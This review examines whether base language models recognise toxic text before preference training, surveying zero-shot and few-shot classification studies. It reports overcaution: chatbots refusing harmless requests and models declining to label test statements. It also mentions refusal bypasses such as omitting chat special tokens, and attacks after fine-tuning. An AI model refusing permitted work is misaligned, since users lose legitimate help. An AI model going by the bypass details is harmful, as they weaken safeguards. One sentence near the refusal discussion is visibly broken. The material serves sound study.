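# Whether base language models recognise toxic text before preference training

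## Base models, preference training and what counts as recognising toxic text

A base model is the product of the longest stage of a large language model's training, in which it learns only to predict the next piece of a text. Most of its training text comes from the web, which includes insults, threats and slurs, so it will continue an abusive passage as readily as a harmless one. Yet some base models can also label abuse correctly when a researcher asks them to. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, reported that pretrained models that had not been trained to classify text recognise much of the toxicity in the text they produce, and called the finding surprising.

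The finding bears on a dispute about what preference training teaches a model. Companies usually do this training before releasing a chatbot. People or other models compare answers, and training shifts the model towards the preferred ones. Afterwards the chatbot declines many requests to write abuse. Preference training may have taught it what harm is, or the model may have already learned to recognise harm from ordinary text and then learned from preference training to refuse.

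### From text predictor to chatbot

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text. This process rewards accurate prediction equally whether the text is a threat or an apology. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

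Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produce the fact, but only Tülu 3 presents it as an answer. This matters for any test of toxicity, because a base model asked about a comment may continue with more comments instead of answering.

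The usual order of stages is pretraining, instruction tuning, then preference training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent version in unusual detail, since the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. The team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering, and on a further 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. They call the result the base model. The mix chosen for maths, code and question answering deliberately included instruction data, which complicates before-and-after comparisons. After the base model, the team did instruction tuning on example requests and answers, then preference training with a method called DPO, and finally reinforcement learning, largely on tasks with checkable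 answers.

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI tuned its base model GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt. On these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts, OpenAI fitted a reward model: a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how well the contractors would like it.
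3. The tuned model wrote fresh answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted the weights towards answers with higher scores.

DPO does away with the separate reward model and adjusts the weights directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

Lambert stresses that instruction tuning pushes the model, token by token, towards one particular answer, while RLHF works on whole responses and also supplies negative feedback. Preference training is therefore the first step in the three-step recipe that pushes the model away from an abusive reply. It applies the standards of particular people; Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, and they do not claim to have captured human values in general.

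### Recognising, avoiding and refusing

A researcher can test three different abilities with the message "I'm going to hunt you down!", which Schick and colleagues use as an example.

Recognition is the ability to tell that a message is a threat. To test it, a researcher quotes the message, asks whether it contains a threat, and compares the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No". Avoidance means that the model doesn't write such messages without being asked, for example when it continues a quarrel from its opening lines. Refusal means that the model declines when a user asks for such a message, for example a note that will frighten a neighbour.

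A base model can do well at recognition and badly at the other two abilities, and people often mistake results about one ability for results about another. For instance, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to use respectful language. This shows an improvement in avoidance, but not whether GPT-3 could have labelled the same outputs as toxic.

Refusal can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Chatbots sometimes decline harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined three chat models and found that the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it correspond to different patterns in the models' internal activity. Refusal also depended heavily on chat formatting. When the researchers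 left out the special tokens that follow the user's message, Llama 3 Instruct 8B refused 58.9% of a set of harmful requests, down from 96%. Since all three models had already learned to refuse, the experiment separates the two abilities without showing which stage of training supplied either. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a 2026 paper on code generation, draws *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026)

 

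*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* distinguishes between containing information about harm and refusing. A model that no longer refuses after harmful fine-tuning may still contain that information.

### Elicited or instilled

On the elicited account, preference training draws on an ability to recognise toxic text that the base model already has. The account derives from the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023), which says that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training selects a format for using them. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training, and *LIMA* used just 1,000. For toxic text, the argument is that the web contains abuse alongside complaints about it, moderators' warnings and news reports of harassment. A model that predicts all of this well has probably had to learn which messages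 draw which reactions.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, offer some support. They froze the base version of Llama 2 7B except for its last layer, which turns internal activity into next-token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. The toxicity score of its answers on the ToxiGen dataset fell from 0.77 to 0.00, the same as the chat model's. Accuracy on school maths problems rose only from 0.037 to 0.140, against 0.230 for the chat model. A shallow change was evidently enough to clean up the output. But the result is weaker evidence about recognition, because a last layer that made polite openings likely everywhere might score just as well without separating toxic from harmless text. The LIMA recipe itself did poorly in this comparison, with a toxicity score of 0.86.

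On the instilled account, preference training creates the recognition. Pretraining leaves the model with loose associations around swear words and slurs, and thousands of human comparisons turn these into a category. General doubts about the superficial alignment hypothesis support this account. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, and that models could acquire new knowledge after pretraining. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Lambert, who finds the elicitation view useful, expects it to hold mainly for light post-training and less for the compute-heavy training of frontier models. But both objections rest largely on reasoning and knowledge tasks, and may not apply to recognising a threat.

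An intermediate account, in which pretraining supplies a rough concept of toxicity and later training redraws its boundary, seems at least as plausible. People disagree about where that boundary lies. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. Web text written by all these groups therefore doesn't provide a single boundary, and somebody has to choose one.

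Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, provide a way to treat the dispute as a matter of degree. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

This is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the required score with access to the model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a small change to the weights, so all three can be compared on one scale. On maths, translation and instruction following, pretraining made strong performance possible, but sometimes only through programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training shortened these programs by orders of magnitude. The study did not cover toxicity, but the same measure can easily be applied to it. If a base model labels toxic text well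 when given only a one-line question, it could already recognise toxicity and that ability was easy to access. Pretraining deserves much less of the credit if good labels require a huge labelled dataset.

The accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | Tests on a base model | Changes to training data | Before and after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | Well above chance with a question or a few examples, even without swear words | Removing toxic text and discussion of it from pretraining weakens recognition | Recognition barely moves while refusals rise |
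| Instilled | Near chance, except where obvious words give the answer away | Preference data matter most | Recognition and refusals rise together |
| Intermediate | Good ordering of mild and severe cases, with errors near the boundary | Pretraining data shape the ordering; preference data move the boundary | Ordering holds while borderline verdicts change |

None of these tests measures recognition alone. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for example, compared adding harmfulness tags during pretraining with adding them only during instruction tuning. After both kinds of model were further tuned on harmless maths problems, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against those with tags in pretraining and about 30% of the time against the others. The timing of the tags clearly affected behaviour, but attack success measures compliance, and a model can comply with a request that it would label as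 harmful.

### What the labels mean

Much of the evidence relies on Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its *How it Works* page defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. It lists separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and other attributes. The scores come from a machine-learning model, so a base model that matches them is matching another classifier's output. Researchers can use the service only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

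Human labels are the alternative. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released nearly 2 million labelled online comments, now known as CivilComments, using almost the same definition of toxicity. They warn that treating the labels as reliable is a significant assumption. Hate-speech datasets such as HateXplain are narrower, chiefly covering hostility towards people because of their identity. Abuse directed at a referee, for example, is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but usually not hate speech. A claim that some ethnic group is inferior may be hate speech even if it is calmly worded and contains no rude words.

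A harmful request is different from toxic text, although the literature often blurs the terms. The threat to hunt someone down, for example, requests nothing. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "toxic prompts" to mean requests for help with crimes as well as hateful language. Its 15 categories are modelled on OpenAI's usage policy. Ten annotators marked every category that applied to each test item, and a majority vote decided the labels. A polite request for bomb-making instructions counts as toxic under this scheme, but probably not under Jigsaw's definition.

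### How researchers score recognition

Accuracy is the share of texts that a model labels correctly. A useless model can still have high accuracy when toxic text is rare. If 8 comments in 100 are toxic, a model that always answers "No" scores 92%. F1 guards against this by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the model flags), so a model needs both to be high to score well.

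AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every toxic text scores higher than every non-toxic one. Borkan and colleagues explain that AUC requires no threshold, the score above which a text counts as toxic. Correlation, usually Pearson's, measures how closely two sets of scores, such as a model's probabilities and Perspective's, follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

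The choice of measure can decide which account a result appears to favour. Suppose a base model scores every comment above 0.5 but consistently scores the toxic ones higher. Its AUC is excellent, but with a threshold of 0.5 it labels every comment toxic, so its accuracy on a balanced test is only 50%. Schick and colleagues dealt with this by setting the threshold on 2,000 separate examples. That is sensible, but it means their test used some labelled data to decide which scores counted as toxic, even though the model was given no worked examples.

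## Zero-shot tests that ask a base model whether a text is toxic

In a zero-shot test, the researcher gives the model a text and a description of the task, but no solved examples. Since a base model may not answer a question, the researcher works out a verdict from its probabilities. One method compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after a question about the text. Another compares the probability of the text itself after a request for something toxic with its probability after a request for something harmless. Two early studies used these methods on small base models and reached quite different conclusions.

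### Self-diagnosis

Schick and colleagues call their yes/no method self-diagnosis. For the threat to hunt someone down, the lines below the quoted text are "Question: Does the above text contain a threat?" and "Answer:". The researchers ignore every next token except "Yes" and "No" and compute

p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

For example, if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.012 and "No" a probability of 0.020, then p = 0.012 / 0.032 = 0.375. The formula ignores the other tokens, which hold the remaining 96.8% of the probability. The method therefore suits base models, because it gives a score even when the model is unlikely to answer the question. Whether 0.375 counts as a threat depends on the threshold.

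The test texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that includes tens of thousands of sentences written by OpenAI's GPT-2. Perspective API had scored them for six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. For each attribute, the researchers took the 10,000 texts with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. A text counted as having the attribute if Perspective's estimated probability was above 50%. The researchers worded the questions using Perspective's descriptions, so the toxicity question used the phrase "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". They set the threshold for the model's answers using the 2,000 separate examples mentioned earlier.

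They tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in a model), and two sizes of Google's T5, with 2.8 billion and 11 billion. They used version 1.1 of T5 because the public checkpoints of earlier versions had already been fine-tuned on many tasks, and so were not base models. The word "self" is slightly inaccurate for T5, which was judging sentences that GPT-2 had written.

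The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any of the six attributes. GPT2-XL, the largest, reached an average accuracy of 72.7% and a correlation of 0.51 with Perspective's scores. The largest T5 reached 87.3% and 0.74. The bigger models also did reasonably well when the question mentioned only "toxic language" without defining it, which suggests that they had partly learned what people call toxic. Schick and colleagues used this ability to steer models away from toxic output.

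They also point out that GPT2-XL's correlation with Perspective on the toxicity attribute, 0.64, is close to the 0.65 that earlier researchers found between human annotators and Perspective. This comparison probably makes GPT2-XL look better than it is. The human figure comes from a small, separate sample of texts, while GPT2-XL's comes from texts chosen for their very high and very low scores. Leaving out the middle of a range usually raises a correlation, because it removes the cases that are hardest to rank.

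### Human-labelled posts and the generative method

Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, tried the yes/no method on three datasets of social media posts that people had written and labelled. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), offensive content of any kind counts as toxic, including sexual content and curse words. In HateXplain, as they used it, only hate speech counts. The dataset they call Civility has offensiveness labels from a 2019 research competition, and about two thirds of its toxic posts attack individuals.

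Their measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic posts. Random guessing scores about 0.50. A model that gives every post the same label does worse. On a balanced dataset, it gets an F1 of 0.67 for one class and zero for the other, which averages to 0.33.

The yes/no method scored between 0.50 and 0.55 with GPT2-large (774 million parameters). This is hardly better than guessing, even though the researchers used the best prompt they could find for each dataset.

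Their alternative is generative classification. Instead of asking for a verdict, it measures how well the text fits two opposite instructions. The positive instruction, y⁺, is "Write a text that contains y", where y is a description such as "ethnic slur or toxic content". The negative instruction, y⁻, is "Write a text that doesn't contain y". For a text x made up of T tokens, the score under the positive instruction is

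s(y⁺) = Σ log P(xₜ | y⁺, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

The score under the negative instruction, s(y⁻), has the same form. The probability that the text is toxic is then

p(toxic | x) = exp(s(y⁺)) / (exp(s(y⁺)) + exp(s(y⁻)))

This is Bayes' rule, assuming that toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common. The threshold is fixed at 0.5, so a text counts as toxic whenever it is more likely under the positive instruction than under the negative one.

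Suppose each token in a 20-token post is about 5.7% more likely after the positive instruction. The difference in log probability is roughly 0.055 per token and 1.1 in total, which gives p = 0.75. This score combines the probabilities of all 20 tokens, whereas a yes/no question uses only the probability of a one-word answer. Wang and Chang argue that this gives the model more chances to tell toxic from non-toxic text. They add that generating text is closer to what GPT-2 learned in pretraining than answering questions about hate speech. One drawback is that small differences add up in longer posts. A 100-token post with the same difference per token would score 0.996, so these scores are not well-calibrated probabilities.

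The negative instruction is another weak point. Schick and colleagues note, in explaining one of their own design choices, that language models at the time often handled negation badly. They also observe that a reader who sees "The following text is not racist" will expect something about race. An instruction to avoid slurs might likewise make slurs more probable, which would narrow the gap between the two scores.

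Wang and Chang also tried putting posts from the target dataset in front of the text. These posts had no labels. They could show GPT-2 what sort of writing to expect, but not which posts were toxic, so the test is still zero-shot in the sense that matters here. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Method | SBIC | HateXplain | Civility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| List of offensive words | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
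| Yes/no question | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Generative method | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Generative method with unlabelled examples | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The word list is a useful comparison because it flags any post containing a listed word, with no understanding of the text. The generative method with examples scored 5 points higher than the word list on SBIC and 8 points higher on HateXplain, but 8 points lower on Civility. Wang and Chang attribute the word list's success on Civility to the keyword searches that the dataset's creators used to collect posts.

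Wang and Chang also looked at a dozen individual posts. GPT-2 correctly judged a wrestling fan's excited remark non-toxic even though it contained a swear word, so it wasn't just reacting to bad language. But it missed a racist joke that contained no slur, and it flagged an automated message about a failed password attempt. The cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common each kind of error is, but a model with a firm grasp of toxicity would be unlikely to flag the password message. Wang and Chang conclude that language models don't understand offensive content well without fine-tuning, and they suspect that developers had filtered such content out of the training data.

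### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of texts. Schick and colleagues kept the two ends of Perspective's range, while ordinary social media posts include many cases on which reasonable people differ. A rough calculation can illustrate the effect. It assumes that every text has a true toxicity between 0 and 1, and that a model estimates this value with a normally distributed random error and labels the text toxic if the estimate is above 0.5. If all the toxic texts are at 0.9 and all the harmless ones at 0.1, a model with GPT2-XL's accuracy of 73% would drop to about 56% when the texts move to 0.6 and 0.4. A model that starts at 87%, like the largest T5, would drop to about 61%. Real texts have more than two levels of toxicity, but the example shows that both studies could be measuring the same modest ability.

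A model's measured accuracy also depends on where the labels come from. Schick and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of 100 passages written by GPT2-XL. On average, the workers found a given attribute in 25.2% of passages, and Perspective found it in 43.8%. The researchers acknowledge that Perspective may rely too heavily on individual words. If so, a language model that strongly associates swear words with toxicity could agree with Perspective more easily than with people. Schick and colleagues also used Perspective's own definitions in their questions, whereas Wang and Chang had to guess which wording would match the rules behind each dataset.

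The human labels are also noisy, as the crowdworkers agreed with one another 84.5% of the time. Their disagreement lowers the highest score any method could reach on human-labelled posts, but not nearly as far as 0.55.

Schick and colleagues also tuned their threshold, whereas Wang and Chang left it at 0.5. On HateXplain, the yes/no method had an F1 of 0.73 for non-toxic posts and 0.26 for toxic ones. A model that answers "No" too readily would produce this pattern, and a lower threshold might have helped. Adding unlabelled examples to the generative method seems to have had an effect similar to lowering the threshold. On all three datasets, the examples raised the F1 for toxic posts (from 0.36 to 0.62 on SBIC) and lowered it for non-toxic posts. Wang and Chang think the examples taught GPT-2 what posts in the dataset look like, but they may just have made it more likely to label a post toxic.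 AUC would help to separate these explanations, but neither study's main results use it.

The models differed too. The largest T5 has about 14 times as many parameters as GPT2-large and reads a passage in both directions, while GPT-2 reads only from left to right. On identical texts and labels, T5 beat GPT2-XL by almost 15 points, so the choice of model matters. But those two models differ in both size and architecture, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the gap.

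### Larger base models and human labels

Early results suggest that size isn't the main reason for the disagreement. Much larger left-to-right models didn't do well on human-labelled posts, at least when researchers simply asked a question.

In *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021) tested Davinci, the most powerful version of GPT-3 then available. They used ETHOS, a dataset of YouTube and Reddit comments that crowdworkers had labelled for hate speech. The zero-shot test had 30 racist comments, 30 sexist comments and 60 that were neither. The prompt asked whether the text was racist or sexist and told the model to answer yes or no. They ran each comment 100 times and read GPT-3's written answers instead of comparing probabilities.

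GPT-3's accuracy was 58% for racism, 55% for sexism and 56% overall. It flagged 79% of the sexist comments, but only 53% of the comments it flagged as sexist actually were. If the test used equal numbers of sexist and neutral comments, which fits the published figures, GPT-3 must also have flagged about 70% of the neutral ones, so it answered "yes" to most comments whether or not they were sexist.

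*OPT* (2022) reports that Meta's OPT-175B, a model about as large as GPT-3, scored an F1 of 0.667 on the same kind of ETHOS test, against 0.628 for Davinci. A program that answered "yes" every time would also score 0.667 on a balanced set, because its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.5. Other combinations of precision and recall give the same F1, so OPT-175B may have done better than answering "yes" every time. The paper also reports that the model handled direct questions poorly and tended to continue as if it were writing a dialogue.

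Davinci may not have been a pure base model in these tests. The OPT team speculated that OpenAI's service had added safety mechanisms to the original GPT-3. *GLM-130B* (2022) describes another ETHOS test on a large pretrained model, but that model's pretraining included instruction data, so its results can't show what a model learns from plain text prediction alone.

The best zero-shot evidence on human labels comes from *Gen-Z* (Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov, 2023), which developed the generative method further. It tested models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters from six families: GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-J, Llama 1 and Llama 2. All had been trained only on raw text, without supervised fine-tuning. *Gen-Z* used no labelled examples or training data from the datasets.

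Their simplest baseline resembles self-diagnosis. It shows the model the text and compares the probabilities of two descriptions, one for each label. A calibrated version divides each probability by that of the same description when the model sees no text. This corrects for some phrases being more common than others. Suppose a description of hateful text has a probability of 0.002 after a certain post and 0.001 after no text, while a description of harmless text has a probability of 0.003 in both cases. The harmless description is more likely after the post, but the post doubled the probability of the hateful one and left the other unchanged, so the calibrated method labels the post hateful.

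The generative version reverses the comparison and measures how likely the text is after each description. Gen-Z, the full method, also puts the source of the text and the subject of the hate into the description, as in "This Reddit post contains hate speech about race". It then adds up the probabilities from up to ten paraphrases of the description, so that one poor wording has less effect. ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them by hand.

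The table below shows macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. HS18 consists of posts from a white supremacist forum, and the other rows are parts of ETHOS, divided by the subject of the hate.

| Dataset | Simple baseline | Calibrated | Generative, one description | Gen-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS18 | 17.4 | 37.2 | 50.2 | 62.6 |
| ETHOS, national origin | 50.8 | 54.9 | 50.4 | 56.3 |
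| ETHOS, sexual orientation | 33.8 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 62.3 |
| ETHOS, race | 27.4 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 60.5 |
| ETHOS, religion | 48.2 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 70.1 |

Across the five rows, the simple baseline averages about 36 and the calibrated version about 52. Both use the same model and no labels, and they differ only in the correction for how common each description is. Scores as low as 17.4 are therefore very weak evidence about whether GPT-J can recognise hate speech. In another uncalibrated variant, the score on HS18 fell to 10.1 with no variation between runs, which is what GPT-J would get by calling every post hateful if about 11% of them were.

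The generative method with one description averages about 54, and Gen-Z about 62. Some of Gen-Z's lead may come from extra information rather than better access to what GPT-J had learned, because a description that names the subject of the hate narrows down what the model has to look for. A moderator with unsorted posts wouldn't have that information.

An average of 62 is also well below what the same method achieved on other tasks. GPT-J with Gen-Z scored 91.7 on deciding whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and 89.9 on a two-way test with Yelp reviews. So GPT-J can classify some kinds of text very well without being trained to, but hate speech is much harder for it. This counts against a strong version of the elicited account, in which recognition is fully formed by the end of pretraining and only needs the right question. The scores also rose steadily as the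 method improved, which counts just as much against the claim that base models have only loose associations. The results fit the intermediate account best.

Another way to use a base model's knowledge is to learn the prompt from labelled data. In *You Only Prompt Once*, He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) kept language models such as T5 frozen and trained a short series of artificial tokens, which are lists of numbers rather than real words, to go in front of each text. On toxicity classification, the method improved on existing classifiers by more than 10% in F1 on average. The test sets included SBIC and HateXplain, but unlike Wang and Chang, He and colleagues counted merely offensive HateXplain posts as toxic.

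This is not a zero-shot result. The SBIC training set alone had 93,346 posts, and the learned tokens may hold a lot of information about what annotators counted as toxic. But the researchers did not change the model's own weights, and they added only a small set of tokens. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, good labels from such a short addition would mean that most of the ability came from pretraining, and that plain questions do not bring out all of it.

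### Llama 3, Qwen and OLMo

The newest models tested in *Gen-Z* were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, from 2023. Zero-shot toxicity tests on later base models are hard to find. Developers have released base versions of Llama 3, Qwen and OLMo, but researchers labelling toxic text nearly always use the instruction-tuned versions, which follow directions and give answers a program can read.

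A result labelled "Base" may not come from a model that has only been pretrained. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) reports "Base" results for two models on 16 hate-speech datasets in four languages. On the seven English datasets, Llama 3.2 1B scored 51.7 and Qwen2.5 14B scored 69.4. "Base" here means the model before fine-tuning on hate speech. The paper describes the Qwen model it uses for labelling as instruction-tuned, so the result shouldn't count as evidence about pretraining.

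*xList-Hate* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its method calls for models that follow instructions and the study uses base checkpoints only as starting points for supervised fine-tuning. The method asks a model ten yes/no questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether the speaker endorses the message or is only quoting it. A small decision tree, fitted to labelled data, turns the answers into a verdict.

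Even so, instruction-tuned models show a limitation of the test, because they can fail it for reasons unrelated to recognising toxic text. *Eureka* (2024) evaluates a range of commercial and open models on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups. Llama 3.1 70B got more than 84% right. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from the same family, did significantly worse, as did the Claude models and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One of the main reasons was that these models often refused to label the statements.

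*Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports zero-shot scores on SBIC of 37.62 out of 100 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, 26.71 for Claude 3 Haiku and 73.99 for GPT-3.5. Llama and Claude both scored above 67 when the prompt included a few examples, so their zero-shot scores must have greatly understated what they could do.

Refusals and unreadable answers are mostly a problem at later stages of training, because base models don't usually refuse and self-diagnosis doesn't need them to answer. When a model does refuse or give an unreadable answer, *xList-Hate* uses much the same comparison as Schick and colleagues. The program adds the opening of an answer and then checks whether "Yes" or "No" is more likely to come next.

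Instruction-tuned models can also flag many non-toxic statements as toxic. In *Wrapper Boxes* (2023), four open models caught between 81% and 96% of the toxic statements in ToxiGen, but only 40% to 52% of the statements they flagged were toxic. Their accuracy ranged from 56% to 72%. This resembles GPT-3's tendency to answer "yes" on ETHOS, and it suggests that instruction tuning doesn't reliably set the right threshold for calling a text toxic.

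In software development, where toxic comments are less common, models can instead miss toxic comments. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) reports zero-shot accuracies of 0.82 to 0.85 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-chat and Gemini 1.5 Flash on comments by software engineers. DeepSeek-chat missed the smallest share of the toxic comments, 46%.

None of these studies can show what preference training added. The newer models are larger than GPT-2, were trained on far more text and went through several more stages of training, so any of these changes could explain a higher score. Olmo 3 would suit a cleaner test because its checkpoints and data are public. Researchers could run both self-diagnosis and the generative method on ordinary human-labelled posts and report AUC, though a good result would be harder to interpret because Olmo 3's base training included instruction data.

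## Few-shot tests and the effect of model size

A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the text the model has to judge. The examples don't change the model's weights, but they can provide information that the question alone does not.

The most basic use of few-shot examples is to establish what the task is. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) asked Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model, "What am I thinking?" In one run it continued with a diary entry about a dream, and in another with plans to see some films. Adding a few question-and-answer pairs to the prompt makes the model much more likely to continue with an answer.

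Examples also show the model what form its answer should take. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, asks the model whether a CivilComments text is toxic and compares its output with "True" or "False". A base model that replied "Yes" to a threat would get no credit, despite recognising the threat. One worked example could fix this without teaching the model anything about toxicity.

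Finally, examples show what a dataset's annotators counted as toxic, which even a capable model may not know. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku, a chat model, labelled about 1.25 million CivilComments comments without seeing examples. It flagged 22.3% of them, while the published error rates imply that the dataset's own labels mark only about 7.6% as toxic. Haiku caught 65% of those, but fewer than a quarter of the comments it flagged were toxic according to the dataset. Haiku can presumably recognise an insult, so much of the mismatch probably comes from its applying a stricter standard than the annotators did.

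A higher score with examples in the prompt could mean that the examples brought out an ability the base model already had, or that the model learned something new from their labels.

### Testing with random and arbitrary labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated these possibilities by changing the labels in the examples. They used three kinds of prompt:

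- **Correct labels** give the model everything: the task, the format and the right answers.
- **Random labels** keep the ordinary words, such as "positive" and "negative", but assign them to the example texts by chance. The model can still work out the task, but it has to rely on what it learned in pretraining to do it.
- **Arbitrary labels** replace the words with numbers, letters or symbols and remove all description of the task. The model can only find out what "0" and "1" stand for by comparing the examples.

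The researchers tested non-instruction versions of GPT-3, along with OPT and Llama 1, on 16 classification datasets covering four types of task, including toxicity detection. When the examples in the prompt had random labels, even the smallest models did better than guessing. With eight examples, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points, and the OPT model of the same size did so by about 5. These scores hardly rose with larger models or more examples. When the labels were arbitrary, small models did poorly, but scores rose steeply with model size. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones.

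These are averages over all the tasks, so they describe few-shot prompting in general. They suggest that a small base model's few-shot score mostly reflects what it learned in pretraining, while a large model may also have learned from the labels in the prompt. This makes high scores from large models harder to interpret.

Pan and colleagues add that the two abilities may not be fully distinct, because a model might match the arbitrary labels to a concept it acquired in pretraining. This seems likely for toxicity. Sixteen yes/no labels carry at most 16 bits of information, far too little to define toxic text from scratch but perhaps enough to pick out toxicity from the many distinctions a model already makes, such as formal versus informal or happy versus sad.

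### Hate speech with one or three examples

After testing zero-shot questions, the GPT-3 study by Chiu and colleagues added examples to the prompts, using comments from the same ETHOS dataset. A single example didn't improve accuracy, which was 55%, compared with 56% without one. The example was always a hateful comment, so the model had no example of a harmless one.

With three examples, two hateful and one not, accuracy rose to 67%. The researchers then gave GPT-3 one racist comment, one sexist comment and one that was neither as examples, and had it choose among those three labels. Its accuracy rose to 83% for racism and 85% for sexism.

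These last figures aren't directly comparable with the 67%. The three-label test had twice as many neutral comments as racist or sexist ones, so a program that always answered "neither" would score 67% in each category. Averaging the accuracy on hateful comments with the accuracy on neutral ones corrects for this and gives about 86% for racism and 83% for sexism, which is still an improvement.

However, the scoring was generous in another way. When GPT-3 judged a neutral comment, any answer that didn't mention racism counted as correctly judging the comment not racist. GPT-3 gave 143 different answers, including "grammar" and "no one cares". Only 65% of its answers matched the correct label out of three, and always answering "neither" would have scored 50%.

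Both versions used three examples, so the choice of comments and labels must have contributed to the jump from 67%. The researchers repeated the three-label test with ten different sets of examples, and accuracy on racism ranged from 72% to 91%. Adding an instruction that listed the permitted answers eliminated nearly all other answers and raised the share of exact matches to 71%. But GPT-3 also labelled fewer comments sexist, and the share of sexist comments it caught fell from 79% to 50%. GPT-3's weights were the same throughout, so these differences must come from the prompt and a little randomness in the output.

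The *OPT* team also added examples to its ETHOS comparison of OPT-175B with GPT-3 Davinci. The table shows F1 scores.

| Prompt | Davinci | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| One example | 0.616 | 0.713 |
| Few examples, yes or no | 0.354 | 0.759 |
| Few examples, yes, no or neither | 0.672 | 0.812 |

OPT-175B improved at every step, although the last row allows a third answer and may not be comparable with the others. Davinci's score nearly halved when the prompt included a few examples with yes/no answers. The OPT team suspected that OpenAI's service had safety controls, which might have contributed to the drop. The team also thought that training on unmoderated social media had helped OPT, an explanation discussed in a later section.

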